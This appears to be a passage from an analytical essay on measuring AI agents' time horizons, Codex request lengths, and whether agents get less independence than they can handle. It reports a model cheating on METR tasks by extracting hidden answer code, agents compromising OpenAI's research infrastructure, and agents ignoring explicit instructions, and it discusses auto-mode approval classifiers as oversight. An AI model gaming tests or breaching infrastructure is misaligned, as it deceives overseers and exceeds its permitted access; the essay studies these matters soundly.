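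Users who leave an agent unsupervised may care more about a 99% horizon, but METR says it can't measure one with its current tasks. It would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, almost all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The table shows 50% time horizons on both suites.

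| Model | Added to METR's list or evaluated | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | None | 11 hours 59 minutes, after the March correction |
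| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | None | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | None | 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the suites, with no change to the model. METR attributes such changes mainly to the choice of tasks and to random variation between runs, so a difference of that size between two models tested on different suites could arise even if the models were equally capable.

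On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so their 50% point is near the longest tasks in the data, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The values in the first four rows of the last column predate the correction. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.2 times the 320 minutes listed for Opus 4.5, but the ratio would be 2.8 if the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%.

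Opus 4.6 also shows how strongly a few results can affect the estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR calculated that if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then have been steeper. Excluding METR's public tasks would have lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

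When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16 hours" is therefore a minimum and doesn't show how far the model was ahead of Opus 4.6.

The three values for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same test, in which METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The value is 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, as METR usually counts them, over 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if they are discarded. The confidence interval for the 71-hour value is wide, at 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks.

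Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for someone deciding whether to let an agent run unsupervised. If the agent responded to the discount bug by changing the test to expect the wrong total, the tests would pass but customers would still pay a cent too much. However, METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. The model may also have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate its capability.

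METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities that are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come from a different set of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier values.

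The rate of growth is more certain than any model's horizon. On the January suite, METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For example, if every task were half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve, but the growth rate would stay the same.

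### What the tests leave out

The January suite is weakest on long tasks, which matter most for recent models. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. Where METR could compare such estimates with measured times, it concluded that 80% were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take only four. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do nearly all of it.

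The test tasks also define success more clearly than most jobs do, because a program has to check each answer. The shop's developer might also want the fix to be readable and consistent with the rest of the project, which an automatic test wouldn't check. In follow-up work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

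Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an example from the November update in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The reported work week therefore shouldn't be applied to tasks that depend on judgement.

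Few of METR's original tasks have consequences for errors, a difference from real work that METR itself lists and Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. Witkin argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since newer models can do more of the same tasks than older ones. But the lack of consequences matters a great deal for unsupervised work. An agent that deletes a database and one that gives up after five minutes can both score zero in METR's test. Deleting the database is far worse for a company, and a time horizon doesn't measure how often that happens.

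METR's tests also include no tasks in which the agent goes back and forth with a human, while in real use someone may answer a question or correct a mistake halfway through. With that help, an agent might complete longer tasks than its time horizon suggests. But a real project can also be harder than a test, because colleagues may never have written down much of what the agent needs to know.

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as computer use and self-driving. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. At that ratio, Opus 4.5's software horizon of 289 minutes would shrink to three to seven minutes for an agent that clicks through a booking site. The ratio comes from mid-2025 models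 and may have changed, but it is a good reason not to apply a software horizon to a browser agent.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's chart implies. He finds that the length of task AI can complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. Real tasks are messier than METR's, so it isn't surprising that AI completes shorter ones. The slower growth challenges METR's measure more, because it would mean that gains on the tests carry over only partly to real work.

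### How much work Codex users ask for

Requested task length is the estimated time a skilled human would need to do the work a user asks of an agent. A time horizon uses the same unit but describes the tasks that agents complete.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request that a model judged to exceed 30 minutes of human work. The share was 70.2% for requests of more than an hour and 25.6% for more than eight hours. In December 2025, the shares were 35.4% for more than an hour and 2.1% for more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues describe the growth in the eight-hour share as nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Measured from December, it is about twelvefold, presumably because the share had already risen a little by January.

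The sample is 0.1% of the people on personal plans who let OpenAI train on their data, so it excludes business customers and OpenAI's own staff, who may ask for very different work.

A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, estimated from the conversations how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced human would need for these requests without AI. No one was timed doing the work. Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 between its estimates and the average of the five fastest human times. This shows that the model can distinguish hard problems from easy ones.

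A correlation can't show whether the estimates are too high overall. If the model doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but a request that takes four and a half hours would count as more than eight. The model's estimates were longer than the Codeforces times, which is partly to be expected because the comparison was with the fastest solvers. Short programming puzzles are also a weak test of how well the model estimates tasks that take a whole day. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

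The 25.6% of users includes anyone who made even one request exceeding eight hours in a month. Suppose every user makes 50 requests a month and each request has the same chance of exceeding eight hours. For 25.6% of users to make at least one, that chance needs to be only about 0.6%, or one request in 170. The typical request could therefore be short, such as a question about an error message. Johnston and colleagues also found that the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to exceed an hour, so people seem to ask for most of the work first and then refine it.

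The shares can also rise because people use Codex more. Under the same assumptions, the one-hour share would rise from 35.4% to 70.2% if each user made 2.8 times as many requests of the same kind. Explaining the rise in the eight-hour share this way would require about 14 times as many requests, which is much less plausible. The growth in eight-hour requests is therefore better evidence that people began to ask for larger pieces of work. Some of that growth could still come from new users, since the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June.

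A request that would take a person eight hours isn't necessarily an eight-hour task in METR's sense. METR doesn't add up the time for work that splits easily into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. If a user asks Codex to correct the captions on 200 images and each takes a person three minutes, the request amounts to ten hours of human work. METR would treat it as a three-minute task done 200 times, and a model with a short time horizon might manage it easily.

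The figures also don't measure whether Codex did what people asked. Someone who can't program might ask for a complete accounting system, which would take a developer months to build, and get a login page and a few sample invoices ten minutes later. She would count towards the 25.6% even if she never used the result. A developer who splits a two-day project into thirty half-hour requests would not count, even if every request produced working code.

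## Whether agents get less independence than they can handle

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic argues that people give agents less independence than the agents could handle, and calls the gap a deployment overhang. Its argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate.
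2. In use, even the 99.9th-percentile Claude Code turn lasts only about 42 minutes.
3. The longest turns grew steadily, instead of jumping with each new model.
4. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while people intervened less often.
5. Therefore, the latitude that people give models lags behind what the models can handle.

Anthropic warns that the five hours and the 42 minutes are not directly comparable. METR tests models without human interaction or real consequences, and its figure measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. In a footnote, Anthropic says it doesn't try to reason across the two measures, but in the main text it concludes that together they suggest agents' independence lags behind what they can handle. If the footnote is right, the argument has to rest on the steady growth and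 the results from Anthropic's staff.

Neither the steady growth nor the staff results are strong enough evidence that agents get less independence than they can handle. Growth can look steady even if each new model causes a jump, because users switch to it at different times. The staff results show that people gave Claude more independence and got better outcomes, but they don't show that people could have given it more still. If independence and capability rose together, Claude may never have had less independence than it could handle.

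It's also unclear what "can handle" means. Anthropic describes autonomy as emerging from the model, the user and the product together, so a model has no single amount of independence it can handle. The same model might safely work alone for an hour on a project with thorough tests, but for only five minutes on one without any.

### Converting human time into running time

If an agent works *s* times as fast as a skilled person, a task that takes the person *H* minutes takes the agent *H*/*s* minutes. An agent that works seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which is almost exactly the length of Anthropic's 99.9th-percentile turn. The difference between five hours and the length of that turn therefore doesn't, on its own, show that agents get less independence than they can handle.

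The figure of seven is illustrative, since METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The table shows how much the results depend on this number.

| Agent's speed relative to a person | Running time for a 289-minute task | Human work in a 42-minute turn | Human work in a 45-second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 96 minutes | 2 hours 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
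| 7 times | 41 minutes | 4 hours 54 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 15 times | 19 minutes | 10 hours 30 minutes | 11 minutes |

If agents work at three times human speed, Anthropic's longest turns contain less than half the work that Opus 4.5 can complete with a 50% success rate, so agents get less independence than they can handle. If agents work at fifteen times human speed, those turns contain about twice as much work as Opus 4.5 can complete with 50% success, so users are asking for more than the model can reliably do. Waiting makes the conversion from turn length to amount of work even less certain. A 30-minute test suite takes just as long when an agent runs it, so a 42-minute turn that includes one may contain only 12 minutes of work at the agent's own speed.

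The comparison may give a different result for newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, which is 103 minutes of running time at seven times human speed. Jellyfish Research found a 99.9th percentile turn length of 94 minutes that spring, so there was still little sign of a gap. But according to a second-hand report relayed by Faisal, models could complete about a week of human work by November 2026. At the same speed, a 40-hour task would take almost six hours. If only one turn in a thousand still lasted longer than an hour or two by then, converting human time to running time would no longer explain the difference between time horizons and turn lengths.

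### How much reliability the user needs

A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes. On the curve fitted to METR's results for Opus 4.5, success reaches 90% only for tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a seven-minute task in one minute, not much longer than the median Claude Code turn of 45 seconds. The seven-minute figure is uncertain, but a user who needs nine successes in ten can only delegate tasks much shorter than the five-hour horizon suggests.

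Most users don't need nine successes in ten, because they can check the result and discard a failure. Suppose a task would take the developer *t* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, checking takes *r* hours, and a failure costs another *d* hours to clean up. Delegating saves time on average if

*p* × *t* > *r* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Delegating a five-hour task with a 50% success rate and a half-hour check saves time on average if cleaning up after a failure takes less than four hours. A user should delegate if a failure only means deleting a branch, but do the task herself or watch the agent closely if it could mean correcting thousands of customers' orders. Any gap between the independence agents can handle and what they get is therefore likely to be largest for work that is easy to check and undo.

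### Short runs when nobody asks for long ones

The agent finished the discount repair in twelve minutes, and it would have stopped then even if the developer had given it permission to run all day.

Demand alone could also explain the length of Anthropic's longest turns. The 99.9th percentile can reach an agent's running time on a task that takes a person five hours only if about one request in a thousand is that large. OpenAI's figures for individual Codex users in December 2025 allow a rough estimate. If each user made 50 requests a month, all equally likely to be long, about one request in 115 exceeded an hour of human work and one in 2,400 exceeded eight hours. The one-in-a-thousand request would then take a person around four or five hours, and an agent working at seven times human speed would finish it in roughly 40 minutes.

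This is far from proof, since Codex users may ask for different work from Claude Code users, and the result depends heavily on the number of requests. The one-in-a-thousand request would be under two hours at 200 requests a month, and over eight hours at ten requests a month. By May 2026, however, requests of more than eight hours had become much more common, which made small requests a less convincing explanation for short runs.

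The size of requests also depends on permission settings and past experience with agents. Someone who expects to approve a hundred prompts may never ask for a whole feature, and someone whose agent failed at a large task last year may not have tried one since. In both cases, small requests would look like a lack of demand but would be a sign of an overhang.

### Errors that cost money

Failing one of METR's test tasks has no lasting consequences, but an agent in real use can do damage that outlasts the run. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls made by agents that other companies build on its models are irreversible, such as those that send an email to a customer. If each call independently had this chance of being irreversible, a run of ten calls would have an 8% chance of including at least one irreversible call, and a run of 100 would have a 55% chance. In practice, irreversible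 calls probably cluster in certain jobs, so many long coding runs would contain none.

Users seem to take this into account. The customers Vorwerck interviewed use auto mode for most of their work but make exceptions. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, uses it for all his coding but approves actions himself when Claude reviews colleagues' code for him. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," said Chad Kunsman of Gusto, who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure.

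These users are cautious mainly in work where mistakes would do the most harm, so it isn't clear that they give the agent too little freedom anywhere. Averaging over all their sessions would hide this pattern and make them look more cautious than the model's test results justify.

### Unaided success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports on agents given tasks by members of its research organisation, who know these systems well. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

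In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam, a technology writer, uses the same data to measure how often agents completed tasks without help. They did so only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a human less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Based on general benchmark scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

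The first two rows of the table below show success rates for unaided work from OpenAI's November update, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The last two rows are estimates from METR's formula, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

| Unaided work by OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
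|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimates at 80% extrapolate from hours down to minutes, so they could easily be wrong. But they are close to Naam's own figures, including an adjusted 16 minutes from the November data, and they help explain why he sees little progress where OpenAI sees a lot. A researcher who accepts a 50% success rate could delegate tasks more than twice as long in October as in March, while one who needs 80% had little reason to change what they delegated. An overhang could therefore have opened up for the first researcher but not the second.

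The averages also cover tasks with very different success rates. Without help, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write software for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

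These figures can also understate what agents could do alone, because people may intervene unnecessarily. Suppose agents finish 40 of 100 tasks without help and another 30 after an intervention. Their measured unaided success rate is 40%, but if they would have finished ten of those 30 anyway, it would have been 50% without the unnecessary interventions. That ten-point difference is the kind of overhang Anthropic means. OpenAI's data can't show how many interventions were unnecessary.

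METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR learned that research at the company advances mostly with AI help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change. Anthropic's researchers would be among the first to know if models could already do much more alone, and they would have strong reasons to let them. But the public can't examine this evidence closely, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of what METR considered most useful.

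*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment with much looser supervision that had poor results. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and stopped with hours left and more than half of the budget for model use unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, such as how long to spend exploring.

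In these two cases the agents had more independence than they could handle. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approaches. Open-ended research is also much harder to check than most coding, so the result doesn't show that an agent needs close supervision to fix a discount bug.

### Evidence that people hold agents back

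The best evidence for an overhang is that people use the same product in very different ways. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output that OpenAI's employees got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% for organisational users elsewhere and 16.5% for individuals. Johnston and colleagues point out that use would look similar wherever the same model is available if adoption depended only on what models can do. They suggest that access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and review processes explain much of the difference.

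Some of it must have other causes. OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, and their work may suit agents better. The figures also show how much people use an agent, not how much freedom they give it. Someone who has never opened Codex contributes to slow adoption without limiting an agent's freedom.

The growth in long requests may also be a sign that users gave agents less independence than they could handle. If the models of December 2025 could already have done some of the eight-hour tasks that Codex users were requesting by May 2026, users had been asking for less than the agents could do. But newer models arrived during those months, and people may have started to ask for more because the agents had improved.

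Auto mode is a more direct test because it changes the permissions but not the model doing the work. Vorwerck reports that agents using it ran nine times as long between interruptions. Zhou's seven-hour overnight run is an example of work that permission prompts can prevent. Engineers at Nuro disliked approving actions one by one, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip the checks. The agent may have been able to do the work before auto mode gave the company a way to allow it.

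Longer intervals show that agents received more independence, but there is an overhang only if they also used it well. Anthropic's evidence on how well they used it is limited to its own tests, comparisons of flagged sessions and reports from satisfied customers.

Blocked actions are hard to interpret too. Gusto found that roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included at least one action that auto mode had denied. Those denials could be cases where the agent tried to go too far, or they could be false alarms. In Anthropic's March test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, about 15% of 40-action sessions would contain a false alarm. Gusto would have to review the denied actions to find out how many were dangerous.

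### When a company takes independence away

OpenAI gave some of its agents less freedom in the summer of 2026. According to its September report, on July 20 OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

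On August 7, OpenAI tightened the rules again for one model, Astra, restricting researchers to running it in higher-security environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. These agents were in training and research, where customer permission prompts don't apply, but the decision is directly relevant to what "can handle" should mean.

OpenAI restricted Astra because it was so capable. A model that can complete longer tasks can also do more damage, so the independence it can safely have may shrink as its time horizon grows. Anyone who used success alone to measure how much more independence agents could handle would count OpenAI's restrictions as wasted capability. That would be a mistake if the restrictions prevented another break-in.

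The restrictions also shifted work to other models. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. An average across all of a company's agents could therefore stay almost the same while its most capable model is given much less independence.

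### What "normal technology" predicts

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer another explanation for a gap between capability and use. They argue that new capabilities may arrive quickly, but people and organisations need time to change how they work, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computers did. They also expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it. The forms of control they describe include monitoring, audits and limits on access, as well as approving each action.

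Narayanan defended this view in a July 2026 keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He made an exception for a future discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, but argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

A deployment overhang would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well, because if adoption is slower than progress in capability, we would expect people to give agents less independence than the agents could handle. The objection that users already delegate about as much as the models can do is harder to reconcile with their view, since it would mean that practice had kept up with capability, at least in coding.

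The slow growth in auto-approval also supports the view that agents get less independence than they can handle. At five sessions per working day, a Claude Code user needs about seven months to reach 750 sessions, and even users with that much experience kept manual approval on in most sessions. Adoption was also limited. Johnston and colleagues report that in June 2026, fewer than 1% of individuals who used either ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of organisational users.

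The strongest case against them is that a vendor can cut permission prompts without waiting for users to trust the agent more. Suppose people start ten million sessions a week with a coding agent, and 40% of them come from users who have never changed the permission setting. If the vendor changes the default, four million sessions a week lose most of their prompts as soon as the update arrives. Anthropic extended its new default to nearly all interactive Claude Code sessions within about six weeks, and many users may not have noticed.

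Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this changed very little about how people work. The same developers still chose the tasks, reviewed the code and were responsible for the results. Organisations kept some control, since administrators could remove auto mode. Anthropic also reversed the change for scripted runs within weeks. This looks like the gradual, negotiated adoption they describe.

This reply is persuasive about jobs and organisations but less so about control. Deciding which actions an agent may take is an important part of supervising it, and for many users a vendor's classifier took over that decision within weeks. An administrator can reverse the change, but only if she knows about it and understands what the classifier misses. The "normal technology" view probably overestimates how long this kind of oversight takes to change, even if it is right that the work itself changes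 more slowly.

Users' requests after a change of default would be a better test. If permission prompts disappear but people keep making requests of the same size and reviewing the results, that would support the "normal technology" view. The view would be in doubt if, within a few months, people in hospitals and banks began to delegate week-long tasks without checking the work. The growth in eight-hour Codex requests is fast enough to be a warning sign, but it covers individual users, whose requests may not have succeeded or led to anything an organisation relies on.

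### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these observations can separate how much independence agents can handle from how much people choose to give them. An experiment that assigned permission modes at random could. Researchers would recruit developers, match them by experience and kind of work, and give them the same tasks on copies of real projects. The tasks would range from about 15 minutes to several days of human work. One group would use Manual mode, another auto mode, and a third bypass mode inside a sealed container. A fourth group would choose their own settings, as they normally do.

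Graders who didn't know the permission mode would judge whether each result was good enough to use. They would also record any harm, such as deleted data, leaked passwords or unrequested changes. The researchers would count the human time spent on approvals, corrections and repairs, since an agent that needs three hours of help to succeed saves little time.

If the group in auto mode did as well as the people who chose their own settings, caused no more harm and needed less human time, then the people who chose were giving their agents less independence than the agents could handle. If results got worse, there would be no such overhang for those tasks. The researchers should report each task length separately, because there could be an overhang for one-hour tasks and none for three-day tasks.

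Success would be fairly easy to measure. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%, the researchers would need about 1,100 tasks in each group. Harm is much harder to measure because it is rare. Detecting a rise from one serious incident per 1,000 tasks to two would take about 23,500 tasks in each group. The researchers could reduce the number of tasks by planting hazards in the projects, such as a misleading instruction or a working password, but the result would then depend on how realistic the hazards were.

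A vendor could get some of the same evidence from ordinary use. Anthropic changed the default at different times for different plans, but customers on those plans differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the change. If it had chosen at random which accounts got the new default first, it could have compared them with the accounts still waiting. A few weeks of data would have covered far more sessions than any laboratory study, though Anthropic would still have needed a reliable way to tell which sessions went well.
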